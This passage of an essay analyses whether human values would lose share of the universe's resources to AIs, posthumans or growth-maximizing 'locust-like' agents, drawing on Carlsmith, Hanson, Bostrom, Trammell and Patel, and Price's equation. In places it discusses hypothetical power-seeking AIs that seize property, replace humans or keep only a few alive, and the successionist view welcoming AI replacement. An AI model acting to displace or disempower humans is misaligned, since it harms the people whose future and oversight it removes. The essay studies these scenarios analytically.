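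Carlsmith adds that some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others, and that agents who rarely stop to think may outpace more careful ones, even if the hasty ones make mistakes by their own standards.

Human values may also lose share because people care less than an AI would about the distant future. Christiano suggested that this would give AIs only a one-time advantage, after which strategy-stealing would work as before. The AI theorist Wei Dai replied that a one-time advantage could still lose much of the universe's potential value. If people and AIs each start with half of all resources, and people invest only a tenth of theirs in long-run influence while AIs invest all of theirs, people have about 9 percent of that influence from the start. Wei Dai also pointed out that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand.

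All these handicaps reduce share, and Carlsmith distinguishes them from races that every party would prefer to avoid. Suppose two groups each claim 500 galaxies but burn 400 of them to keep up with each other. Each ends up with 100 galaxies, half of what remains. If they had agreed to go slower, each could have kept nearly 500. The race leaves their shares unchanged but destroys about 80 percent of what each could have kept. Arms races have the same structure. Both sides want a way out, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that they could agree on one, especially with better technology for making credible commitments. Locust-like agents would reject the agreement because they want to burn galaxies.

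Carlsmith conceded that it is a little unfair to search all possible values for ones that would beat ours. Many rivals would have scruples or dependents of their own. Locust-like agents are a threat only if someone creates them or selection produces them. Selection might produce them gradually, because an agent that comes to value growth for its own sake gains a small advantage over one that does not.

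One commenter on the talk estimated that leaving locust-like agents entirely unrestrained would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 percent. The estimate rests on a guess that there is an 80 percent chance that defense in space will take far fewer resources than attack. In that case, locust-like agents would take little from anyone else. Otherwise, they would take or destroy nearly everything. The commenter thought defense would probably have the advantage because an attacker has to use a lot of resources to send forces a long way, while a defender who arrived first needs to spend only a small fraction of the local resources.

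Hanson and Sandberg both assume in their models that defense takes few resources. Sandberg's reason is that defenders could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them, which makes invasion pointless for anyone who wants those resources. That would not deter attackers who only wanted their rivals gone. The commenter also acknowledged that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets because they could not dodge quickly enough. The estimate also leaves out vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread and destroy everything in its path. The commenter put the chance that advanced agents could trigger it at around 40 percent.

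The 20 percent figure also makes sense only if locust-like agents start with very little, because cheap defense would protect their territory as well. If they made up half of the early frontier, human values could lose half of everything without a single attack. (The figure also treats whatever locust-like agents hold as worthless, which is debatable.)

### Patience and saving

Saving is the economic counterpart of the advice to expand first and spend later. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that under full automation, the most patient investors would end up owning almost everything. By full automation they mean that plentiful machines can make every good or a close substitute for it. Their prediction about inherited fortunes assumes that property rights last.

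In their account, diminishing returns have so far tended to limit how much richer savers can get than everyone else. A worker gets little use out of a third hammer, so as the rich buy more tools, each additional tool earns less and each worker earns more. Robots that can do the workers' jobs remove this limit, because a new robot doesn't need a person to operate it. The return on capital no longer falls as capital accumulates, and almost all income goes to the owners of capital. Each owner's wealth then grows at the rate of return multiplied by the fraction of income saved.

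If investments return 20 percent a year, a fund that reinvests everything grows by 20 percent a year, while the wealth of a family that spends a tenth of its income grows by 18 percent. If they start out equal, the family has about 16 percent of their combined wealth after a century, although it is about 15 million times richer than before. At a return of 5 percent, the same habits would leave it with 38 percent. The same difference in patience therefore matters more when growth is faster. The rich also tend to earn higher returns than the poor, partly because they can buy into private companies, and this would widen the gap.

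Patient investors also need to take the right amount of risk. Suppose an investment gains 60 percent or loses 40 percent each year with equal probability. Its average return is 10 percent, but someone who puts everything into it typically loses about 2 percent a year, because one good year and one bad year turn $100 into $96. Someone who puts in about 42 percent of their wealth each year and keeps the rest in cash typically gains about 2 percent a year. That fraction comes from the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. If everyone saves the same fraction and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow this rule almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth. They correspond to the rational trader with logarithmic utility in the market models.

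The winners must also keep saving for generations. Today an heir who squanders a fortune can get a job and start again, but under full automation the family could never catch up. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more people to use trusts to restrict their heirs' spending, and AI agents may be especially good at keeping such commitments. Charities could also do well, because although American foundations generally have to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, that would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

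So human values are not bound to lose this contest. A charity that wants people to flourish can save as patiently as anyone else. Deciding when to stop saving is harder. Colonists can start spending when they reach the last galaxy, but an economy that keeps growing has no such point. The charity has to spend to do any good, and once it starts, it loses share to funds that never spend.

Readers of the essay disputed who would own the capital. One argued that AIs would own it, and that the human share would fall to roughly zero. The reader reasoned that rapid technological change creates new kinds of assets, which AIs would understand long before human investors did, so people could not keep up by buying a bit of everything. Trammell and Patel assume instead that AI advisers would invest on their owners' behalf, and that everyone with the same budget would get equally good advice. The reader's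 objection undermines their claim that today's rich and their heirs would inherit the world, but it doesn't affect the mechanism, because patient AIs would gain share from impatient ones in the same way.

The same reader objected that the essay treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture shapes them. A family could keep its fortune for centuries and end up wanting things its founders would have hated. Another reader doubted that wealth would mean the same thing after AI transformed the economy.

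Governments could also tax capital heavily, as Trammell and Patel propose, but this would work only if countries cooperated, because investors can direct new investment elsewhere. At a return of 100 percent a year, an investor with equal holdings in two countries could have twice as much in the one with lower taxes after a year. Competition would continue even if governments capped inequality. The future might then belong to whoever had the most children, since a large family would no longer leave each child much poorer.

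### Handicap times duration

If holdings compound at constant rates, and those of agents with human values grow more slowly than their rivals' by a gap d, the ratio of their holdings to their rivals' after T years is its starting value multiplied by e^(−dT). The change in the ratio depends only on the product of the gap and the duration, so a gap of 1 percentage point for a century reduces it by the same factor as a gap of 0.01 percentage points for 10,000 years.

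| Gap × duration | Example | Final share, starting from 50% | Final share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 points for 100 years | 49.8% | 9.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 points for 100 years | 47.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 1 point for 100 years | 27% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 3 points for 100 years | 4.7% | 0.55% |
| 10 | 1 point for 1,000 years | 0.005% | 0.0005% |

A one-time loss reduces the starting ratio by a fixed factor, and the loss doesn't grow over time. If people invest only a tenth of their half in the long run, as in the reply to Christiano, the ratio drops from 1 to 0.1 and their share falls to 9 percent. A product of 1 then reduces their share further, to 3.5 percent.

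Spreading through space doesn't compound in this way, but the duration of the race still matters. The Eudaimonians fall behind by their speed penalty multiplied by the distance traveled, and they lose heavily once that gap approaches their head start of 10 light-years.

A small share falls by no more than half if the gap in annual growth rates, multiplied by the number of years, stays below about 0.69. Over 1,000 years, that allows a gap of 0.07 percentage points. At a 20 percent return, spending about 0.35 percent of income on anything other than growth produces a gap of that size. If the competition lasts 10,000 years, the same spending cuts the share by a factor of about 1,000.

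## Whose share should be counted?

The human share could mean the share that human beings hold or the share that serves human values, and the two can move in opposite directions. Carlsmith's example of the hired guard includes labor, the values that direct it, and the children whom the parents value. Today these three usually go together, since most people work partly to look after themselves and their families. In the Forethought interview *Consciousness and Competition*, Carlsmith argued that they may separate once AIs do most of the work.

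| Possible future | Are there still humans? | Who controls most resources? | What do most resources serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs do all the work for human owners | Yes | Humans | Things humans value |
| AIs with other aims keep a few humans alive | Yes | AIs | The AIs' aims |
| Humans own everything but now care only about growth | Yes | Humans | Growth |
| Uploads with human values outlive the last biological human | No | Uploads | Things humans value |
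| Power-seeking AIs replace humans and happen to be conscious | No | AIs | Growth, with some things humans value as a by-product |

If we count only living humans, we have to call a world of people who care only about growth a success and a world of uploads who love music and their friends an extinction.

Humans could also disappear without anyone dying early. Rueda (2022) explains in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* that heritable genetic changes could accumulate until modified people could no longer have children with unmodified ones, which is a common biological test for separate species. If every family chose such changes, *Homo sapiens* would end when the last unmodified people died of old age, though their modified grandchildren might still share most of their values.

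Hanson worries about the opposite case, in which humans survive and their values change. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that old people find that culture has changed "even apparently in its deepest values". *Considerations on Cultural Drift* summarizes his argument that the world has far fewer distinct cultures than it used to, that they change faster, mostly because of activism and competition for status, and that selection does less to weed out harmful changes. Hanson expects falling birth rates to shrink the population and innovation to stop within about 50 to 100 years, and he expects insular groups that have many children to become dominant. Humans would still own everything on Earth, but the values of today's majority would have lost most of their share to those of other humans.

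### Change from within

Eudaemonic agents could keep all their property and still lose their values. Bostrom points out that to preserve those values, the original agents must either live on with unchanged preferences or pass their values on undiluted. Otherwise, as many agents must convert to eudaemonic values as convert away from them.

Error correction can prevent faulty copies, but it would be harder to foresee what happens when someone combines modules from different minds, gains a new ability, grows up or hears a persuasive idea. Bostrom thinks preventing every unwanted change might require a static society that banned experiments and social reorganization, and that such a society would be undesirable in itself.

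He suggests that people could make safety pacts instead. Before modifying herself, an upload could make a copy and give it the power to undo the changes if she turned into someone she would not have approved of. This should work well against sudden changes but might fail against slow ones, because a hundred successive copies could each approve a small step even though the first would have been appalled by the result.

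Conversions can also keep a group's share from falling to zero. Suppose that in each generation 1 percent of eudaemonic agents' offspring become fitness-maximizers, while 0.1 percent of fitness-maximizers' offspring become eudaemonic. If both groups reproduce equally fast, eudaemonic agents settle at about 9 percent of the population. If fitness-maximizers double every generation and eudaemonic agents only replace themselves, the eudaemonic share settles at about 0.2 percent, and both groups' numbers then double every generation. But selection would favor fitness-maximizers whose offspring never converted, so the eudaemonic share might eventually fall further.

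### Separating selection from drift

A formula from evolutionary biology separates the growth of rival lineages from the changes within each one. George Price, a former chemist, derived it around 1970, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the fraction of a lineage's resources that goes to ends humans value, and z̄ is the average of z over all lineages, weighted by their holdings. A lineage's relative growth w is its final share of all resources divided by its initial share, so w averages one. Δz is the change in z within a lineage. The covariance measures selection, and it is negative if lineages that devote more to human ends grow more slowly. The other term measures drift within lineages, which Gardner calls transmission.

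The proof takes one line. The new average is E(w(z + Δz)), so

Δz̄ = E(w(z + Δz)) − E(z) = [E(wz) − E(w)E(z)] + E(wΔz)

The second step uses the fact that E(w) is one, and the expression in square brackets is the definition of covariance.

Suppose two lineages start with half a unit of resources each. Lineage A devotes 80 percent of its resources to ends that humans value. Its resources then double, while the percentage devoted to those ends falls to 70. Lineage B devotes nothing to those ends, and its resources quadruple.

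| | Lineage A | Lineage B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Devoted to human-valued ends | 0.4 (80%) | 0 | 0.4 (40%) |
| Holdings at the end | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Devoted to human-valued ends | 0.7 (70%) | 0 | 0.7 (23.3%) |

Lineage A's share of holdings falls from a half to a third, so its w is 2/3, and lineage B's is 4/3. The selection term is ½ × ⅔ × 0.8 − 0.4, a loss of 13.3 percentage points. The drift term is ½ × ⅔ × (−0.1), a loss of 3.3 points. Together they account for the fall from 40 percent to 23.3 percent. Yet the resources devoted to human-valued ends rise from 0.4 to 0.7 units, and would reach 0.8 without the drift.

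Drift that continues for long enough can outweigh growth. Suppose a lineage's holdings grow by 2 percent a year, while the fraction it devotes to human ends starts at 80 percent and falls by 3 percent a year. After a century the lineage is about 7.2 times richer, but it devotes only about 4 percent of its holdings to those ends, and the absolute amount has fallen by almost two-thirds. Absolute extinction of human values could thus happen inside a lineage that kept getting richer and had no competitors.

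Price's equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing by itself. According to Gardner, van Veelen and colleagues likened it to the footballers' joke that a team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that this is what a child learning the game needs to know. For human values, the equation shows that a forecast requires knowing how much each lineage's aims are changing, as well as how fast each lineage is growing.

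The split between selection and drift also depends on how we group the agents. Suppose lineage A consists of families that devote everything to human-valued ends and families that devote nothing, and nobody changes their mind. The devoted families grow from 0.4 to 0.7 units and the others from 0.1 to 0.3. The lineage still doubles, and the share it devotes to human-valued ends still falls from 80 to 70 percent. But if we treat each family as a lineage, selection accounts for the entire loss of 16.7 points. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that the equation's two terms represent distinct causes only under substantive causal assumptions.

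Drift may change values more than selection does. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, suggests that the apparent design in cultural traditions may come more from biases in how people pass them on than from selection among them. AIs are also hard to fit into the usual Price equation, which gives every descendant exactly one parent, because an AI that a company trained on the writing of millions of people has no single parent. Borgstede (2025), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, extends the equation to descendants with many parents by giving each parent a degree of influence, but concedes that influence is often hard to measure.

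### Are posthumans our descendants?

Drift is a loss only if we object to what our descendants come to want. Hanson thinks we should be slow to object. In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that it hardly matters whether our descendants are machines or flesh. They might be more powerful than we are and want different things, but parents have worried about that since ancient times.

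He went further in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), where he called future human-level AIs "literally our descendants". He counts anything that codes for behavior as a gene, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs tendencies toward laughter, love, art, law and democracy, and he expects AIs to pass these on to the AIs they build. He compares people who fear AIs to someone who would ban leaving Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber those who stayed.

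Hanson also appeals to natural selection, which favors creatures that favor their descendants. That explains why parents love their children, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to welcome a particular successor. As Bostrom notes, if a plague killed all mammals, the germs would have proved fitter, but their victory would not be good.

Hanson's advice to study descendants before rejecting them is more persuasive. *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on a book by Bostrom, quotes Hanson's comparison with parents who want to disown a child for refusing to fight in a war. The parents should first ask whether patriotism is one of their core values or just an opinion they picked up to support something deeper. Foragers despised the ways of farmers, and farmers despised those of industrial workers. Hanson admits that someone who has studied the lives of future beings in detail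 and still rejects them may be right.

Hanson's one condition is that a successor must be able to adapt and survive. This condition, the theme of his interview in The Trajectory's *Robin Hanson*, explains how he can accept AIs with strange values and still worry about cultural drift among humans. He objects to changes that leave a civilization unable to sustain itself.

In Carlsmith's reconstruction of Hanson's case in *Does AI Risk “Other” the AIs?*, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and seize property, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless. Hanson thinks both expectations are false, so he regards the extra fear as a bias. The charge of bias therefore depends on a forecast of what AIs will do. A reader of the 2012 comment similarly argued that people have often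 differed from their ancestors but have rarely had both the power and the desire to exterminate them.

Hanson also argues that evolution has been competitive for four billion years and has produced lives worth living on average. Carlsmith answers with a story about three fish. A small fish creates a middle-sized fish, which can create a big fish that would eat it. The middle-sized fish may be glad that the process went far enough to create it, but it has every reason to stop there. This seems a good reply, especially since human history contains very little evidence about what extreme competition would favor.

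Some writers would welcome successors because their lives might be better than ours. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that parents who are going to have a child should have the one with the best prospects in life. If humanity is going to have descendants anyway, the same reasoning might favor posthuman ones. Rueda quotes Savulescu's suggestion that there might be reason to bring about "such vastly superior lives" instead of prolonging our own species. Rueda notes that this reasoning might support human extinction, but concludes that a full program of posthuman evolution would be ethically flawed. It is also unclear who would have the duty to carry it out, since no one person or body chooses humanity's descendants the way parents choose whether to have a child.

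A related argument appeals to efficiency. *Eigenism* (2026) describes it as a temptation for utilitarians, who want to maximize total welfare. If the resources that support one human could support many contented digital minds, utilitarians seem to have a reason to let machines replace us, perhaps just by not interfering as economic forces displace humans. *Eigenism* rejects this conclusion and proposes restricting AIs' autonomy until society has assimilated them.

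Such views have a growing following. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes milder advocates such as Daniel Faggella, who opposes human suffering but is open to digital species replacing humanity. It also describes Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship an AI godhead. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on an invitation-only symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor", where the former congressman Brad Carson argued that AI should remain a tool. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that these ideas could spread because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and seeing replacement as noble or inevitable makes people feel better. That might explain why the ideas become popular, but it doesn't show that they are false.

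Critics of succession often care about descent itself. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* contrasts the evolution of humans from chimps with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. The essay favors having our actual descendants spread through space, even if they spread more slowly and achieved less total welfare. Hanson would presumably reply that AIs trained on human culture are much closer to us than llamas are to chimps. The disagreement is partly about whether culture is enough to make something a descendant.

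*Alignment and Succession* argues that a lineage has a right to keep living and holding power even if someone proves that another lineage would be better. One reader objected that the founders of AI companies could claim the same right to defend their businesses and their view of the world. But a right to keep one's own part of the universe doesn't include a right to take everyone else's, so the objection weakens the argument only slightly.

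Others would accept successors that meet certain conditions. Scott Alexander wrote in *Should The Future Be Human?* that it would be a loss, perhaps a total one, if consciousness disappeared from the universe. He would also be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals. Someone with this view would count only some posthumans towards the human share, depending on facts about their minds that nobody yet knows how to establish.

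### What might power-seeking agents keep?

For most of his argument, Carlsmith assumes that a good future needs powerful agents who aim at good things. He has also asked whether agents selected only for power might keep some good things by accident. If they did, a future in which human values had no share might still be worth something.

Carlsmith has come to regret the word "locust", because it sounds dismissive and casts such agents as pests or enemies. He also points out that agents competing for galaxies would need advanced science and great intelligence to build excellent spaceships and outwit rivals. This would make them unlike real locusts, which don't plan, or a cancer, which dies with its host. He concedes that a simpler, self-replicating blight might do well for a time, but thinks that enough competition would eventually force it to solve new problems.

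Those minds may or may not be conscious. Carlsmith argues that consciousness doesn't depend on being made of biological material. If your brain turned out to be a computer made of gold, a silver computer running exactly the same program would report being conscious for the same reasons, since the metal doesn't affect any step of the program. He grants that this is less conclusive for real brains, whose parts may be impossible to replace one at a time. He also grants that a simulation can lack properties of the thing it simulates, as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

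Even if machines can be conscious, selection might favor ones that aren't. Consciousness might come with any mind sophisticated enough to model itself and examine its own thoughts, in which case competition could hardly eliminate it. Or competition might eliminate any consciousness that doesn't make agents more productive. Carlsmith regards the question as open. Consciousness alone would not be enough to make the world good, because a world of conscious agents who suffered constantly might be worse than a world with no conscious agents.

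He is more doubtful about other good things:

- Pleasure might accompany getting what one wants, and power-seeking agents would presumably want things and sometimes get them. Carlsmith finds this harder to believe than the case for consciousness.
- Beauty might come with efficient design, as it does in a gazelle. But missiles are not especially beautiful, and factories are only a little better.
- Cooperation is often useful, so agents might be reliable partners to anyone who could help or hurt them. That would do little for the weak.
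- Variety might survive if strategies kept changing as they do in an ecosystem, so the universe would not have to fill up with copies of one design.

Some people hope that very intelligent agents would discover what is truly good and act on it. Carlsmith replies that selection could still remove the motive to do so. Suppose being wrong about one small area of mathematics made an agent more powerful. Intelligent agents would tend to get mathematics right, but with enough competition the winners would be those that got that area wrong. Selection could remove moral motives in the same way if acting on them put agents at any competitive disadvantage. The best hope might be for competition to end before that happened, leaving the winners free to think about what to do with what they had won.

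Carlsmith compares the likely result to nature today, which some people love and others find horrifying. He thinks the chance of a really bad outcome is too high to let competition run unchecked. His examples suggest that knowledge and cooperation among equals would be most likely to survive, because they help agents win, and that leisure and concern for the weak would be among the first to disappear.

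### Scoring a mixed future

Most futures would contain some things that people value and lack others, so anyone who applies either test has to decide how to score them. Econlib (2016) quotes Hanson's ratings of possible futures, from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best. He gave a 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave a 5 to reaching an age of uploads, mainly because civilization would then have a decent chance of continuing. If biological humans died out a year later, he lowered the score only to 4.9. The questioner wrote that this was what he had "expected and feared". Someone who cared only about biological humans might well give that future a zero.

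Suppose humans start with 100 units of resources and devote 60 to things they value. Later there are 1,000 units. Humans own 50 and devote 20 to those things, while uploads own 450 and devote 180. AIs own the other 500, of which 100 happen to support lives that humans would value.

| What we count | Units at the start | Units later | Share at the start | Share later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings of biological humans | 100 | 50 | 100% | 5% |
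| Holdings of humans and uploads | 100 | 500 | 100% | 50% |
| What humans and uploads devote to human-valued ends | 60 | 200 | 60% | 20% |
| Everything that serves human-valued ends | 60 | 300 | 60% | 30% |

The share falls under every way of counting, but the absolute amount falls only for biological humans. The last row also assumes that the AIs are conscious. If their lives matter only when they are conscious, and the chance of that is 10 percent, the expected total is 210 units, or 21 percent.

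We also have to say which values count. Hanson imagines descendants who communicate by text, gradually stop talking aloud and lose most of their interest in music, though they still love art in other forms. The value has nearly vanished if we define it as music, but has changed little if we define it as artistic expression. Hanson finds this future perfectly acceptable, and asks why anyone should want to preserve values at one particular level of detail.

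Carlsmith doesn't want to preserve today's values exactly, because he thinks they are incoherent and that people still have a great deal of moral progress to make. On his view, some drift would be improvement. If lineage A's founders would, after careful thought, have approved of moving half the resources that the lineage diverted from its original ends, the final figures would be 0.75 units and 25 percent instead of 0.7 and 23.3 percent. But it would be hard to find out what they would have approved of, especially if only their descendants were left to ask.

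Finally, measuring a share requires a unit. Counting resources favors whoever owns the most, while counting minds requires deciding how much machinery makes one mind. Carlsmith estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as one Nvidia H100 chip, and that Nvidia's installed chips were equivalent to about 4 million H100s at the time. If computing power were a fair measure of minds, those chips would amount to one artificial mind for every 2,000 people. Using Restrepo's upper estimate of 10¹⁸ operations a second for the brain, they would amount to one for every 2 million people.

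## Is a shrinking share a loss if nothing human shrinks?

However we count human values, the share of resources that serves them could fall towards zero even as the amount keeps growing. Nobody would have taken anything from anyone, and every generation of humans might be richer than the last. Bostrom still called this outcome a disaster, because of what else could have been done with the resources the fitness-maximizers claimed. Whether he is right depends on what would otherwise have happened to those resources, and on how much another galaxy would benefit people who already have plenty.

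### The argument from lost opportunity

Bostrom gives the argument in two sentences. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. Fitness-maximizers will take most of the resources that nobody owns yet.
2. Eudaemonic agents could otherwise have had those resources.
3. Eudaemonic agents would have put them to much better use.
4. Extra resources keep adding a great deal of value, however much eudaemonic agents already have.
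5. Missing out on an enormous amount of value is a disaster, even if nobody ends up worse off than before.

Premise 1 is a forecast. Bostrom says in a footnote that strict property law might protect what eudaemonic agents already own, and that they might also claim some new territory before more efficient rivals reached the rest. But if these agents could expand first and spend later, as Carl Shulman proposed, they might claim far more than Bostrom expects.

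Premise 2 depends on which alternative we compare against. Humans who would never have left the solar system lose nothing when someone else settles Andromeda, so a loss requires a better outcome that people could actually have brought about. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) defines a best feasible future as one in which things go about as well as they would in the luckiest one case in 10,000. Nearly every future falls far short of that standard, so calling one of them a disaster tells us little. A treaty that negotiators had a decent chance of getting would be a fairer comparison, but the loss would then be smaller.

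Premise 3 is almost true by definition for fitness-maximizers, because they spend everything on growth. It may well be false for other posthumans, who might live better lives than ours with the same resources, so Bostrom's argument is not an objection to posthumans in general. Eudaemonic agents might also waste their resources or use some of them to do harm.

One example that bears on premise 5 is a child who never learns to read because nobody built a school. Most people would call this a serious loss, even though nobody took anything from her. The example supports Bostrom only up to a point, because the child exists and would have been better off with a school. If the unclaimed galaxies would have held people who now will never exist, nobody is in her position. People who think it good to create happy lives will tend to accept premise 5, while others will ask who has lost anything.

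Premise 4 is about how value grows with resources, and ethical views differ enormously on it.

### What Bostrom is really measuring

Later in the same paper, Bostrom seems to contradict himself. He wants eudaemonic agents to own as much as possible, or at least to own something. Other agents, such as property-owning robots, might reduce the eudaemonic fraction and still do more good than harm. He wouldn't try to eliminate such agents, since many are harmless or useful. He worries only about those that leave eudaemonic agents with less room overall.

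The two passages fit together if Bostrom is comparing what eudaemonic agents have with what they could have had. He is imagining rivals who take space and sunlight that eudaemonic agents would otherwise have used when he calls a falling share a disaster, and rivals who create new wealth and leave eudaemonic agents with more of it when he says a falling share might be beneficial. The share falls in both cases, but only the first kind of rival leaves eudaemonic agents with less than they could have had. His fallback goal, that eudaemonic agents should own at least something, is to avoid absolute extinction, so it doesn't depend on share either.

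Some algebra shows when share is a good stand-in for what he cares about. Let H be the holdings of eudaemonic agents, T everyone's total, and M the most that eudaemonic agents could have held. Then

H/T = (H/M) × (M/T)

The left side is the eudaemonic agents' share, and H/M is the fraction they got of what they could have had. The two are equal when M equals T, meaning that eudaemonic agents could have had everything that anyone now has. This is roughly true of a race for a fixed number of galaxies.

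If rivals produce wealth that eudaemonic agents could never have had, M is smaller than T and the share overstates the loss. Eudaemonic agents could even have as much as possible at every date while their share tended to zero. If the world is much poorer than it could have been, M is larger than T and the share understates the loss, since a group that owns all of a ruined world still has a share of 100 percent.

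Three imaginary futures show the difference. Suppose that in each, humans are the only eudaemonic agents and could have held 10,000 units. In the Homestead, they own all of a small world. In the Sliver, they own 1 percent of a large world, and in the Half, they own 50 percent of that same world.

| Future | Total units | Human share | Human holdings | Fraction of the attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
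| Homestead | 10 | 100% | 10 | 0.1% |
| Sliver | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 1% |
| Half | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 50% |

The Homestead ranks first by share and the Sliver last. The Half ranks first by holdings and the Homestead last, and the fraction of the attainable gives the same order. Holdings and the fraction of the attainable always agree when the attainable amount is the same, but they can disagree when it differs. For example, a group with 100 units that could never have had more holds less than a group with 5,000 out of a possible million, but the first group has everything it could have had and the second has only 0.5%.

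Anyone who went by share alone would choose the Homestead over the Sliver, although humans have ten times as much in the Sliver.

### How much is an extra unit worth?

Holdings matter because of what people do with them, so we also need to know how much value a given amount x of human holdings produces. Here are three simple possibilities.

| Value of x units | Homestead | Sliver | Half | All 10,000 |
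|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 10 | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Bounded: x/(x + 10) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Threshold: 1 if x is at least 50, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

None of these functions gives the Homestead a higher value than the Sliver, because none ever falls as holdings grow. But they differ in how much value larger holdings add. Going from the Sliver to the Half adds 54 times as much value as going from the Homestead to the Sliver on the linear function, but only about a fifth as much on the bounded function and nothing on the threshold function.

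One way to find out which function you hold is to consider gambles, which MacAskill also uses to define amounts of value. Suppose you could have the Sliver for certain, or a 3 percent chance of the Half and a 97 percent chance of extinction. On the linear function the gamble is better, since 3 percent of 5,000 is 150. On the bounded function, the chance of the Half would have to be at least 91 percent. Most people would probably find the 3 percent gamble appalling, which suggests that they don't think value is linear. (They might also think it better but wrong to take, because it risks other people's lives.)

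The linear function fits total views, on which the value of a future is the sum of everyone's well-being. If one star can support a trillion good lives, a second star can support another trillion that count just as much. MacAskill and his coauthor Fin Moorhouse estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach. On a total view, an ideal society that stayed in the Milky Way would then achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, so Bostrom's word "disaster" is hardly an exaggeration.

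The bounded function fits the idea that needs can be satisfied. *Better Futures* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in freedom and great happiness, without war or needless suffering. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, observes that it seems common sense not to give up this utopia for a 99.9 percent chance of extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of a better future, however good that future is. If this judgment is right, a few planets could give humanity most of what is worth having.

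This idea is harder to make precise than it looks. Suppose the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, and aliens somewhere already have a million units' worth of good lives. Human holdings then add so little to the total that the curve is almost straight over the range they cover. With the same bounded function, going from the Sliver to the Half once again adds 54 times as much value as going from the Homestead to the Sliver. Someone could avoid this by applying the bound only to the difference that humans make. But MacAskill notes that such a view can favor one option over another that is at least as likely to reach every level of total value, and more likely to reach some. That seems a serious drawback, though so does accepting the 3 percent gamble.

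Moral views concerned only with particular people tend to support a bounded function or a threshold. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, empty galaxies are no loss to the people who might have lived there. But a strict version implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, an implication few people accept.

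Existing people might also be able to use far more resources than we would guess. An uploaded person could buy more hardware to run faster, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom expect the gain to be almost proportional to the cost until the speed nears the limits of technology. So even someone who cared only about people alive today might have a use for vast resources.

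Only views that give weight to relative standing or control make share important in itself, and only those views can put the Homestead first. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers people who want to be richer than as many others as possible. One such person is satisfied once he is the richest of all, but a population of them can never all be satisfied. Wanting to be richer than others gives humans a reason to mind a falling share only if they compare themselves with posthumans. Most people compare themselves with neighbors and colleagues, and their standing in those groups could stay the same however rich posthumans became.

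Minding the loss of control is more reasonable, but it matters what humans lose control of. In the Sliver, they might still govern themselves on their own 1 percent and lose only the power to decide what happens to everyone else's 99 percent. Someone who thinks humanity ought to direct the whole future will see this as a serious loss, but someone who wants people to run their own lives need not, provided that the small share is secure.

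We may also be unsure which function is right. Suppose you think the linear and bounded functions are equally likely. If you scale both so that having all 10,000 units counts as 1, the Sliver scores 0.01 on the linear function and 0.91 on the bounded one, for an average of 0.46. If you instead scale them so that the first tiny bit of resources counts equally on both, the Sliver is worth only about 1 percent as much as having everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse object to the first method, which scales by the best feasible future. Anyone who used it would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its former weight when astronomers discovered that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. The objection is good, but under the second method the result depends almost entirely on the linear view, even for someone who thinks that view is probably wrong.

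### What a ten-thousandth could buy

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate how little humans might need by comparing three ways of dividing all resources between humans and *super-beneficiaries*, their term for beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. Humans could get everything, super-beneficiaries could get everything, or humans could get 0.01 percent and super-beneficiaries the rest. On a total utilitarian view, the third option is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be more than 90 percent as good as giving humans everything, because total resources would be so much larger than they are today.

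The 90 percent is a guess, but the bounded function gives the growth it would require. Suppose humanity's current resources get it halfway to the best life that resources could provide. Then 0.01 percent of total resources would be worth 90 percent as much as all of them once the total reached 90,000 times what humanity has now. At 5 percent growth a year, that would take about 234 years. The Sun alone has more than enough energy, since 0.01 percent of its output is about 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

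Even fairly ordinary digital minds could be super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the energy that sustains one human for a month might run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also think faster than humans and feel more pleasure and less pain. Humans evolved to feel intense pain because an animal can lose its whole future in a few seconds but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Engineers designing digital minds would not have this reason to make pain stronger than pleasure.

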